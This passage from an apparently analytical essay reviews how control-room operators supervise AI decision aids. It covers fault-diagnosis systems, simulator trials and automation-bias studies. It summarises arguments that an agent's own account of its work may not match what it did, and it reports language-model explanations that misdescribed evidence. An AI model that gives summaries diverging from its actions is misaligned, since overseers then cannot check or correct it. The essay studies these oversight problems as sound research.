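PRO-AID holds equations that describe the plant when nothing is wrong. Each equation links several sensors, and the difference between its two sides is called a residual. In a healthy plant, the residual stays close to zero. One part of the loop is a heat exchanger in which hot sodium warms cooler sodium flowing the other way. If the flows are equal and no heat escapes, the hot side cools by as much as the cold side warms:

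Residual = (hot inlet − hot outlet) − (cold outlet − cold inlet)

Suppose both differences are 100°C, so the residual is zero. If the hot outlet's thermometer then reads 10°C too high, the hot side seems to cool by only 90°C and the residual becomes −10. The nonzero residual shows that something is wrong, but this equation alone can't show which of the four thermometers is at fault.

PRO-AID identifies a fault from the pattern of equations that fail. In the test, the loop's operators added 10°C to the reading of the hot outlet's thermometer, TC 117. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero. The delay occurred because the software is designed to wait until a difference is too large to be noise. All five equations use TC 117, and none of the other three thermometers appears in all of them. Two flow values do, so the equations that still balanced are also needed to distinguish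 TC 117 from those values. PRO-AID correctly identified TC 117.

A program called the symbolic engine sits between PRO-AID and the language model, GPT-4. NEI Magazine's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* describes it as a graph of information that serves as the model's knowledge base for the plant. The graph records which sensors each equation uses and which faults would make the equation stop holding. GPT-4 receives this record with the latest results and turns them into an explanation.

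The replies that Dave and colleagues print have flaws, although Argonne's press release, quoted by Enlit World, claims that this constraint "acts to eliminate hallucinations". GPT-4 named the right sensor and listed the failed equations, but gave two different equations the same label. Asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, it replied that they would have produced a different pattern but didn't describe that pattern, so an operator couldn't check the answer.

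The reply about a healthy thermometer, TC 119, is more worrying. GPT-4 reported that its average reading was rising and its readings were "becoming less consistent", then concluded that it was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but the evidence would fit a faulty sensor equally well. The supervisor should therefore see the symbolic record next to the prose. An engineer can check a failed equation by hand when it is shown with its sensors and their current values.

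The published test covers one planted sensor fault, and nobody measured whether operators understood the explanations. According to Argonne National Laboratory, PRO-AID can also list possible faults ranked by probability, which would give the supervisor rival diagnoses to compare. The software stops using a sensor in its calculations once it classifies the sensor as failed. This makes sense if the sensor has failed, but if it hasn't, the software may be excluding the only instrument that contradicts its diagnosis. A removed sensor should therefore stay on the display, with the reason for its removal.

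Argonne also uses generative AI to turn an image of the plant's piping diagram into the input for PRO-AID's model. An engineer would need to check the result carefully, because a missing connection would affect every later diagnosis. Experience at two gas power plants suggests that such errors can be common.

### The gas-plant assistant: fixed retrieval from control logic

The assistant at those plants, from the equipment maker GE Vernova, helps engineers and operators investigate alarms and automatic shutdowns. It searches the control logic, the network of small programmed operations that determines, among other things, when a turbine shuts down. An engineer can take hours to trace one shutdown signal back through that network.

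Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, first tried to have an AI model read the logic from a 6,979-page PDF. The model's output looked plausible on single pages, but over the whole document only about half of the connections it extracted were correct, and it copied 36 per cent of the equations exactly. Many connections crossed from one page to the next, and 65 per cent of the pages weren't diagrams. The developers then asked the controls engineers, who knew that the original design software could export the same information as a table.

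Ordinary software builds a graph of the logic from that table in under 30 seconds. The graph for one plant with seven controllers has 221,406 nodes, mostly signals and operations, and 402,240 connections. The plant rebuilds the graph from a new export whenever the control logic changes and keeps each version, so an engineer can tell which configuration an answer came from.

The software first assigns each question to one of eight types, such as "what produces this signal?", using a language model if simple rules don't settle it. It declines questions that fit none of the types. If a name matches several components, it prompts the user to choose one, which is essential when a single name can occur in more than 150 places. Fixed code then retrieves the evidence and records whether a size limit stopped the search early. Finally, a language model writes an explanation of the result, but it can't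 alter the graph the user sees.

An earlier version used an agent that chose its own searches. Fu and Gabriel compared the two on 40 questions, with three runs of each and the same language model:

| Measure | Agent | Fixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for correctness | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
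| Overlap in evidence between repeated runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The correctness scores are the weakest of these results because another language model assigned them and the questions came from templates built around a single alarm. Fu and Gabriel treat the scores as a comparison of the two designs, not as an estimate of accuracy in the field.

The overlap matters more for supervision, because two people who asked the agent the same question could get different evidence, and sometimes the agent answered without retrieving any. Fixed retrieval gives everyone who asks the same question the same evidence, which also makes it possible to reconstruct afterwards what the supervisor saw. However, it can answer only eight types of question. Fu and Gabriel still think agents are useful where nobody can list the possible searches in advance.

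They also replayed a real shutdown from October 2025. The signal that triggered it meant that a valve's measured position didn't match its commanded position. The graph showed which conditions could produce that signal, and archived readings showed which one had occurred. The command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve hadn't moved. The crew at Three Mile Island couldn't make this comparison from its panel, which showed only the command.

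Even when the evidence is good, the language model can describe it wrongly. In the sample answer that Fu and Gabriel print, the model describes a signal called L14HT as a "high-temperature condition". In the standard numbering for electrical protection devices, 14 denotes a speed device, so the description looks like a guess from the letters HT. An operator who trusted it would check temperatures. The plant's own description of each signal should appear beside its name, so that the model doesn't have to guess.

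The assistant can read plant data but cannot operate anything, and the two plants use it mainly to investigate past events. Site rules prevent the plants from sending usage records to GE Vernova. Fu and Gabriel therefore say that they did not measure any change in operators' response times or in how much of the time the plants were able to run.

Fixed software can both gather the evidence for a conclusion and check the conclusion itself. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM assistant that sorts equipment into "Normal", "Needs Attention" and "Not Enough Data". A language model chooses the category, and the software then classifies the equipment separately using written rules. With a general instruction, the model's choice matched the rule-based one about 70 per cent of the time. When the instruction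 spelled out the criteria, agreement rose to about 90 per cent.

In a trial on roughly 1,500 pieces of equipment, a substantial share fell under "Not Enough Data". A control-room assistant should also be able to report that it lacks enough data, because a model that must always name a cause will do so even when the readings don't justify it. The IBM rules use the same records as the model, so they can't catch errors in those records. Checks that don't depend on the assistant's data need to be arranged separately.

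### Seeing into the loop independently

PRO-AID and the gas-plant assistant both let a person inspect evidence that the language model didn't write. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight is meaningless unless the person in the loop can "independently see into the loop".

They argue that people have to watch an agent while it works because nobody can test it on everything it might do. But agents produce plans, searches and results faster than anyone can read them, and people who have to approve one step after another stop looking closely. The agent's own account of its work may not match what it did, so a supervisor who sees only that account has no independent way to check the work.

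Mitchell and colleagues, like Bye, worry that people who mostly supervise lose the skills they need to supervise well. Approvals can also become training data, so if tired reviewers accept summaries because they are fluent, training on those approvals may make the agent's summaries more fluent but otherwise no better.

Mitchell and colleagues only partly agree that better explanations and fuller logs would solve this problem. They argue that people rarely study each detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or can make the reader fixate on the agent's answer. They also reject the idea that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act.

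Their most useful remedy for tracing evidence is to compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. Software can do part of this, such as flagging any reading that the summary cites but the agent never fetched. Like Hildebrandt, they recommend that reviewers form their own view first. They also recommend asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds. Developers can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which in a plant simulator would be a wrong-advice trial.

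This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers who supervise coding software. Control-room crews have the advantage that they train regularly on simulators, work from procedures, and already have instruments whose readings don't pass through the assistant. Experiments have tested whether people make good use of such evidence when the advice is wrong.

A plant can easily lose that advantage accidentally. If a new control room replaces the panel with a screen that the assistant composes, the supervisor's "independent" check may rely on the same data feed as the recommendation. Engineers should trace both back to the sensor before counting them as two sources. For the few readings the crew would use to decide whether to stop emergency cooling or isolate a steam generator, they should have a qualified instrument on a display that keeps working when the assistant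 is switched off.

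## What decision support does to operators in simulator experiments

An evidence chain protects a plant only if operators use it, and an assistant may change how they work. Researchers from Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Austria looked for such changes in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their assistant was not a language model, and most of its users were students. The experiment is still useful to plant managers considering buying an assistant, because it also tested two cheaper aids, better alarms and better procedures.

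### Four control rooms and three faults

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. One group had basic alarms and paper procedures. Another had prioritised alarms and paper procedures. A third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the last had the same setup as the third plus AI support.

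All participants faced the same three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow into the tank by hand. In another, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. The participant had to switch to a backup, which took two minutes to start, and slow a pump in the meantime so the pressure fell less quickly.

The hardest scenario was an alarm flood. A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and only a field operator could repair the fault. The participant had to keep the reactor's temperature under control until the run ended at 18 minutes.

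### How the assistant reached its advice

The core of the assistant in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) was an influence diagram, a network that links readings, possible faults, the operator's choices and the cost of each outcome. The researchers built the diagram mostly from the plant's physical equations.

The diagram detects a fault by checking whether the readings belong together:

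Conflict = log [(P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × …) / P(all the readings together)]

In an invented example, the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 95 per cent of the time and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, but the two occur together only 0.1 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.001, or 47.5. Its logarithm is positive, which signals a conflict, so the software looks for a fault that would explain the combination, such as a failed controller.

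To choose an action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

Expected utility of an action = sum of (value of outcome × probability of outcome)

The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If one action left a 10 per cent chance of an explosion and another left 1 per cent, their expected costs would be $100,000 and $10,000, and the software would recommend the second. It forecasts ten minutes ahead, in steps of one minute.

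The diagram can recommend only a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained on the simulator by trial and error (reinforcement learning), picked an exact figure, in this case 5.6. If its figure fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range. This is the kind of confinement Bye recommends for machine learning, because the learned program can't give advice outside limits that an engineer can inspect.

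Participants saw the advice in a box on the screen, which gave the probable cause, the likely consequences and a shortened procedure. The box often showed the cause before the first alarm sounded. Participants acknowledged the advice by pressing a button, which blinked whenever the advice changed.

### Faster work on the simple faults

Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 of the 92 participants. The table shows the main differences with a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in 20.

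| Aid | Failed pressure control | Lost nitrogen supply | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms, compared with basic alarms | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer errors; more alarms acknowledged and silenced; reactor under control for longer |
| On-screen procedures, compared with paper | Faster response | Fewer very good and very poor runs | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI support, compared with on-screen procedures alone | Faster reaction and recovery; fewer alarms; fewer procedures opened | Faster reaction, response and recovery; fewer alarms; milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

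The table leaves out accuracy, or how close participants came to the setting in the written procedure. Amazu and colleagues report that accuracy improved with AI support after the loss of nitrogen. But they calculated it as a squared error and filled in six missing values with zero, which is a perfect score.

They also report better "overall performance" with AI support in both tank faults. They graded performance by recovery time, counting the quickest quarter of participants as optimal and the slowest half as poor, so this isn't a separate benefit from faster recovery. AI support did not significantly change the share of participants who failed to save the tank, perhaps because few failed with or without it.

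Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the actual times for 42 participants, apparently from the same on-screen-procedure and AI groups. Reaction time ends at the first switch from automatic to manual control, and response time in the tank faults ends at the main corrective action.

| Average time in seconds (standard deviation) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failed pressure control: reaction | 276 (46) | 107 (131) |
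| Failed pressure control: response | 339 (150) | 259 (170) |
| Lost nitrogen supply: reaction | 267 (80) | 63 (84) |
| Lost nitrogen supply: response | 361 (103) | 155 (169) |
| Alarm flood: reaction | 190 (117) | 117 (56) |
| Alarm flood: response | 788 (208) | 680 (226) |

With AI support, participants reacted almost three minutes sooner to the failed pressure control and more than three minutes sooner to the lost nitrogen supply. In a real incident, that could be most of the time available to respond. Some of the gain probably came from early warning rather than better decisions, because reaction time was measured from the start of the fault and the assistant could flag the fault before any alarm sounded. An earlier alarm might have achieved part of the gain for much less money.

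After the pressure control failed, the average reaction was much faster with AI support, but the standard deviation was almost three times as large. Two standard deviations above the average is about 369 seconds in both groups. This is only a rough guide, because the times don't follow a normal distribution, but it suggests that the slowest people may have gained little. A plant that plans for slow crews therefore can't rely on the improvement in the average.

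### Little measurable help in the alarm flood

Operators most need help during an alarm flood, but AI support had very little measurable effect there. Of ten measures in that scenario, only the number of acknowledged alarms differed significantly between the group with AI support and the group with on-screen procedures alone (p = 0.018). If the ten tests were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result by luck.

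More acknowledgements may not be an improvement, because acknowledging an alarm takes one click and doesn't fix anything. Amazu and colleagues treat a higher acknowledgement rate as better alarm management in their results, but elsewhere they suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that the operator hasn't recognised the critical one.

In the flood scenario, Amazu and colleagues define response time as the time of the participant's last action before the temperature spiked. They call it "survival time", and longer is better, up to the full 1,080 seconds. Participants with AI support lasted 108 seconds less on average. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08 in one analysis and 0.06 in the other), so it doesn't show that the AI did harm, but the shorter time doesn't mean that participants responded faster.

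The study was also too small to rule out a benefit. With 21 people in each group, the usual test would more than half the time miss a drop from 50 to 25 per cent in the share of people who let the reactor overheat.

Prioritised alarms helped operators more than the AI assistant did during the alarm flood. They significantly reduced errors (p = 0.034), which were counted as runs in which the reactor set off its highest temperature alarm. Several other measures also changed, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI because its users already had prioritised alarms and so had less room to improve. Even so, a plant with a poor alarm system would be wise to fix it before buying an assistant.

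The weak result may be partly due to the kind of advice the assistant gave. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the assistant's recommended cooling setting rose and fell continually in the flood, so following it exactly required constant, abrupt adjustments. These would be easy for a machine but not for a person who was also dealing with dozens of alarms. In the flood, participants drifted further from the recommended values, reported more workload and took longer to act.

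Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software make the adjustments itself or leaving people to handle such faults manually. A less drastic option would be for the software to recommend settings that a person can hold for several minutes. They hint at this option when they write that the software needs to account for human delay.

The flood results also fit poorly with the advice Mietkiewicz and colleagues draw from the experiment. They recommend that operators use the ordinary procedures when there is time, and decision support mainly when time pressure prevents that. This would protect operators' understanding of the plant, but it would mostly limit the assistant to conditions like the flood, where it made the least measurable difference.

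### Awareness fell, and workload is uncertain

Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness increased with AI support, but report in their results and discussion that it was lower. They also report 47 participants, although their two groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. In an earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, they wrote in the results that overall performance was better without the AI, but in the discussion that it was better with the AI.

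Statistical tests by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, on what appear to be the same two groups, help settle the question of awareness. To measure awareness, they interrupted participants during each run with short questions about the plant's present state, what would happen next and how complex the situation seemed. After each run, participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire.

Scores on the live questions were significantly lower with AI support overall and for monitoring and intervention, but not for planning. The questionnaire showed no significant difference, so participants may not have noticed that they knew less. A supervisor who didn't notice would have no reason to check the instruments more closely. However, the live questions also covered how complex the situation seemed, so lower scores could partly mean that the assistant made the task feel simpler.

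Claims that AI support lowers workload need more caution. Abbas and colleagues report a lower perceived task load with AI support, averaged over the scenarios. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in total score on the standard workload questionnaire (p = 0.59). Of its six parts, only frustration was lower with AI support. Operators benefit from being less frustrated, but they may still have just as much to do.

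Physiological data give some evidence that AI decision support lowers workload. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, used data from 41 participants and adjusted for differences between them that were present before the first critical alarm. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and they were 5 to 9 per cent narrower in the group with AI support (p = 0.003). Average pulse was 7 to 9 beats a minute lower in that group, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not significant. Skin temperature and sweating didn't differ significantly either.

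Pupils narrow in brighter light as well as when mental effort falls, and the two groups looked at different parts of the screen. Abbas and colleagues' eye-tracking maps show that people with AI support concentrated on the suggestion box and the controls, and looked less at the written procedure. AI support probably reduced mental effort somewhat, but the evidence doesn't show that it freed attention for checking.

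Participants seem to have varied a lot in how much they checked the AI's advice. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six of the participants who had the AI. The one with the least industry experience followed its suggestions and ignored the procedures. The one with the most experience followed the procedures and ignored the suggestions, failed, and still gave the AI a high rating for trust. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast matters because newcomers are the most likely to need an assistant and the least able to judge its advice.

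In the same data, participants who thought it important to validate the AI's advice opened more plant displays. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that telling people to validate would make them do so.

Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model on the plant's readings, the alarms and the participant's actions to predict when a person was about to fail. They report 95.8 per cent accuracy in the flood. A warning from the model could prompt a colleague to step in. However, the researchers identified the model's "failure" state by comparing it with runs whose outcomes they already knew, and they left live testing with operators for future work.

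These analyses describe one experiment and many of the same people, so they are not independent confirmations.

### A nuclear experiment with students

In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested a rule-based assistant for nuclear control rooms with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators. After training and passing a qualification test, the students used the assistant and its database of symptoms to identify which abnormal operating procedure applied. The assistant filtered out irrelevant information and put critical alarms first.

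According to Abbas and colleagues, a decision support system reduced students' errors and decision time by 25 per cent each and raised their decision accuracy by 18 per cent. The students also reported less mental workload and preferred having the system.

These are good results for a task that suits an assistant well, since a procedure has entry conditions that an operator can check. But as Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out, Hsieh and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the results don't show whether the students understood the plant any better. The formaldehyde experiment would also have looked like a much clearer success without that measure.

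A more recent rule-based system by Kang and Lee supports the first response to a nuclear emergency. It cut the number of tasks by 95 per cent in scenario tests, but Kang and Lee didn't measure awareness either.

### Licensed operators at Halden

The formaldehyde results fit a long-standing prediction in automation research. More automation should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it should also lower situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation fails.

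Jamieson and Skraaning tested this prediction with licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulations at the Institute for Energy Technology's control-room laboratory in Halden, Norway. They did not find the expected drawbacks. This is important evidence against assuming that results from students will hold for professional crews.

Several factors could explain the difference. Licensed operators know the plant well enough to follow it without collecting every reading themselves. They work in crews, so one person can watch the plant while another deals with the automation. They also train to check equipment after every action, a habit that a student can't pick up in a short briefing. On the other hand, a realistic scenario has so many sources of variation that a study could easily miss a moderate negative effect, especially since licensed operators are hard to recruit in large numbers.

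Wickens, who helped devise the four-stage model of automation, and his colleagues replied that the Halden experiment did not properly test the prediction. The dispute matters because automation is supposed to harm operators' performance most when it fails, and good performance while it works is little evidence of how they will perform then.

Skraaning and Jamieson later argued that researchers think of automation failure too simply, usually as a function that stops working, when failures can also arise from the way several systems and their operators interact. An AI assistant could easily fail this way. It might run perfectly, summarise a frozen sensor reading in clear prose, and confirm what the crew already believes. A trial that only switches the assistant off would not test for this kind of failure.

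The Halden experiments tested conventional automation, not AI assistants that give fault diagnoses in words. Plant managers can reasonably conclude from them that a loss of awareness isn't inevitable, but not that their own crews will avoid it.

### Trials with language models, and what is missing

The evidence on language-model assistants is much weaker, because none of the experiments described earlier measured how control-room operators used one. Honeywell's pilot in Texas involved working operators, but the company didn't report what they did with the forecasts.

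Halden is a natural place for better trials. The draft programme for its October 2026 meeting, IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026*, includes Skraaning's talk "Making Sense of Automation", a talk by Hildebrandt and colleagues on adaptive procedures, and a simulator study in which operators lose their overview display. Another talk uses language-model-based systems as a cybersecurity case study. No title mentions a trial in which operators used a language-model assistant, though a talk may cover more than its title shows.

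A review of the wider literature, *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, covers 81 studies, but 50 of them are conference papers, which often present early work.

Applying the formaldehyde results directly to a language model would be risky. The assistant tested there gave short, structured advice within limits set by physical equations. A paragraph written by a language model would take longer to read and could be wrong in ways that an influence diagram could not.

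The most obvious gap is that both experiments with AI or rule-based support used students rather than licensed crews. Participants in the formaldehyde experiment did not work as a crew and had no shift supervisor to direct them or technical adviser to question the diagnosis. Licensed crews might catch more of an assistant's mistakes, but they might also treat its advice as another colleague's opinion and assume that someone else has checked it.

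The experiments also don't test long-term use. Participants in the formaldehyde study used the assistant for three runs of 15 to 18 minutes each, whereas operators at Novovoronezh may use OISS for years. After hundreds of correct recommendations, a crew may check less and lose practice, as Bye fears. It may also learn where the assistant is weak and supervise it better. A short trial would easily miss either effect.

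The experiments didn't test an assistant that gives persistently wrong advice, which is the most serious gap for anyone setting up oversight. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended settings as optimal and counted departures from them as errors, so a participant who followed every suggestion without looking at the plant would have got a perfect score. The assistant did make one small mistake after the loss of nitrogen, when it first diagnosed a failed control valve, then corrected itself about ten seconds later because the readings still didn't fit. None of the measures shows whether anyone noticed the wrong diagnosis before the assistant corrected it.

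## Whether people notice wrong advice and find the evidence against it

The formaldehyde-plant experiments didn't test whether operators would notice wrong advice. Researchers in aviation, medicine and programming have deliberately given people wrong advice and counted how many noticed. Their participants included pilots, doctors and nurses, but no control-room operators. Some of these studies also help explain why people miss errors, and laziness is only a small part of the reason.

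### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a supervisor checks an AI assistant's advice, rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, accepting it as a miss, and rejecting good advice as a false alarm. A supervisor who rejects everything never misses, so a high hit rate is little evidence that someone can tell wrong advice from good unless the false-alarm rate is also known.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI as this kind of signal detection, in which a person collects cues until there is enough evidence to step in. The cue has to be available in time, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The crew at Three Mile Island noticed the hot drain pipe but misinterpreted it.

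### Why people miss rare errors more often

Signal detection theory predicts that people will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they check just as carefully. Suppose a supervisor's checks add up to a suspicion score for each recommendation. Good advice scores 0 on average and wrong advice scores 2, but both vary with a standard deviation of 1, so some good advice looks worse than some wrong advice. The supervisor rejects anything above a threshold. The threshold that gives the fewest mistakes overall is:

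Threshold = 1 + ½ × ln (share of good advice / share of wrong advice)

| Share of advice that is wrong | Best threshold | Wrong advice caught | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The supervisor is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in every row. The threshold rises because a high score is more likely to come from good advice when nearly all the advice is good. When 1 per cent of the advice is wrong, a supervisor makes the fewest mistakes overall with a threshold that misses nine errors out of ten.

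A miss in a control room can be far worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times worse, the best threshold in the last row drops back to 1.0 and the supervisor catches 84 per cent of the errors. But in 1,000 recommendations, the supervisor would reject about 157 good ones to catch 8 of the 10 wrong ones. I doubt any crew would keep rejecting that many good recommendations for long.

Giving the supervisor better evidence works much better than making them more suspicious. If the checks were good enough for wrong advice to score 4 on average, the supervisor could catch 80 per cent of the errors while rejecting fewer than 1 in 1,000 good recommendations. This holds even if only 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the supervisor treats missing an error as no worse than rejecting good advice.

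People may also check less when errors are rare. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on automation bias in nuclear safety reviews, describes "learned carelessness", in which users of a reliable tool learn that checking is usually a waste of time. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time may then cause its worst failures after people have got used to it. In the example above, if the supervisor looks at less evidence, the two average scores move closer together and the catch rate falls further.

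In most experiments, the advice is wrong far more often than a decent assistant's would be, which probably inflates the rate at which participants catch errors.

### Following the computer when the gauges disagree

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's job. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

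Students with the aid overlooked 41 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid still improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. A buyer who looked only at the total would conclude the aid was a success, so it makes sense to count performance on wrong advice separately.

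These students underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. But those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who had automation bias explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the explanation didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed, so a plant that relies on a training talk would not reduce errors of omission.

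Trained pilots did no better with one false warning. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the flights went from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help to confirm a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway.

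On a questionnaire, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs of one it would be safer to leave the engine running. Aviation Today reports that they filled in the questionnaire after the flight, while Stein writes that they had stated the rule beforehand. If they answered afterwards, some of them may have been thinking more clearly than they had been in the cockpit. Either way, people who know the rule may still not apply it when an alarm goes off.

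Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically. The article doesn't say how many crews took part, so these figures are only a rough indication.

The cockpit evidence doesn't make clear whether people fail to look at the other indicators, or look at them and believe the computer anyway. A plant would need a different remedy in each case. Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios, one of which is set in a nuclear control room. Sixty-one students imagined they were shift supervisors. For half of them, the computer reported that the core was overheating and recommended an emergency shutdown, while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the others, the gauges showed overheating and the computer found no problem.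 Each question gave the reliability of the computer and of the gauges as either 80 or 90 per cent.

The students showed no overall preference for the computer. Two similar scenarios, about an aircraft engine and a car, gave the same result. Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they act before checking anything else, not because they discount what they find.

The nuclear students preferred doing something to doing nothing. They followed the source that called for a shutdown, whichever it was, in a little over two-thirds of their choices, and the preference was stronger when doing nothing could have released radioactivity. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive but usually safe. The same preference would be much more dangerous if an assistant recommended cutting back emergency cooling when operators should leave the automatic systems alone.

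If Skitka is right, a simple way to keep people from following bad instructions is to put the contrary reading right next to the recommendation. But the scenarios made the task easy by stating in plain words what the gauges indicated and how far to trust them, so the students didn't have to work out what a set of numbers meant. Two medical experiments show what happens when people have to interpret the evidence themselves.

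### Contrary data on the same screen

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment they published in npj Digital Medicine. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. Participants sometimes worked without AI and sometimes saw an AI prediction that the patient would need emergency attention, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both. Every case showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), so participants could see this evidence whatever the AI predicted.

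Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

Participants scored well if they gave high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others, but neither account gives the formula behind those percentages. A fall of 120 per cent can't be a fall in the share of correct answers, which can drop by 100 per cent at most. There are two other possible readings, and the damage is serious on both. The percentages could measure the change in the gap between the two groups' ratings. If participants without AI rated emergencies 4 points higher than other patients, a fall of 100 per cent would close the gap, and a fall of 120 per cent would put emergencies 0.8 points below the others. Or the percentages could measure the change in the size of participants' errors, in which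 case misleading predictions roughly doubled them.

Adding notes that highlighted the data to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data didn't support the prediction. Rayo's explanation, quoted by Ohio State University, is that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Notes without a prediction also moved people towards the AI's assessment, though less strongly.

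The AI did poorly on cases that nurses found easy without it, and it caused them to fail at those cases. Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong. The researchers don't attribute the failures to a lack of effort or a decision to defer to the AI.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Skitka. The bar and the vital signs were on the same screen, but the bar stated a conclusion, while the vital signs were numbers that participants had to interpret. In a control room, it would probably help to state what a contrary reading means. Operators can easily skip past "Reactor building pressure 4 kPa above normal". They would be more likely to weigh it against a confident diagnosis if the text added, as the rewritten summary does, that a burst tube alone should not cause it.

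An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether people can catch a bad model by seeing how it reached its answer. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed short case descriptions of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent.

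| Advice shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations seem to have recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, but this could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

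University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows why explanations can fail to expose wrong advice. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its explanation was a heat map laid over the X-ray, which highlighted features such as bone density that are related to age but not to pneumonia. The heat map therefore showed that the model was using irrelevant features, but clinicians still followed its advice. To object, they had to understand what the colours meant and then why the highlighted area was irrelevant. An operator using Cho and Lee's coloured plant diagram would have to do much the same.

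These figures give a rough break-even point. If good advice adds 2.9 points and biased advice subtracts 11.3, the AI helps on average as long as fewer than about 20 per cent of cases get biased advice. Many assistants would easily meet that threshold. But the average is the wrong test for an incident, because one wrong diagnosis can outweigh the benefit of dozens of slightly better ones.

### Checks that could not expose the error

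The nurses and doctors judged evidence that someone had given them, but a supervisor often has to decide what to look up. In a study published in 2026, people overseeing a coding agent got this decision wrong.

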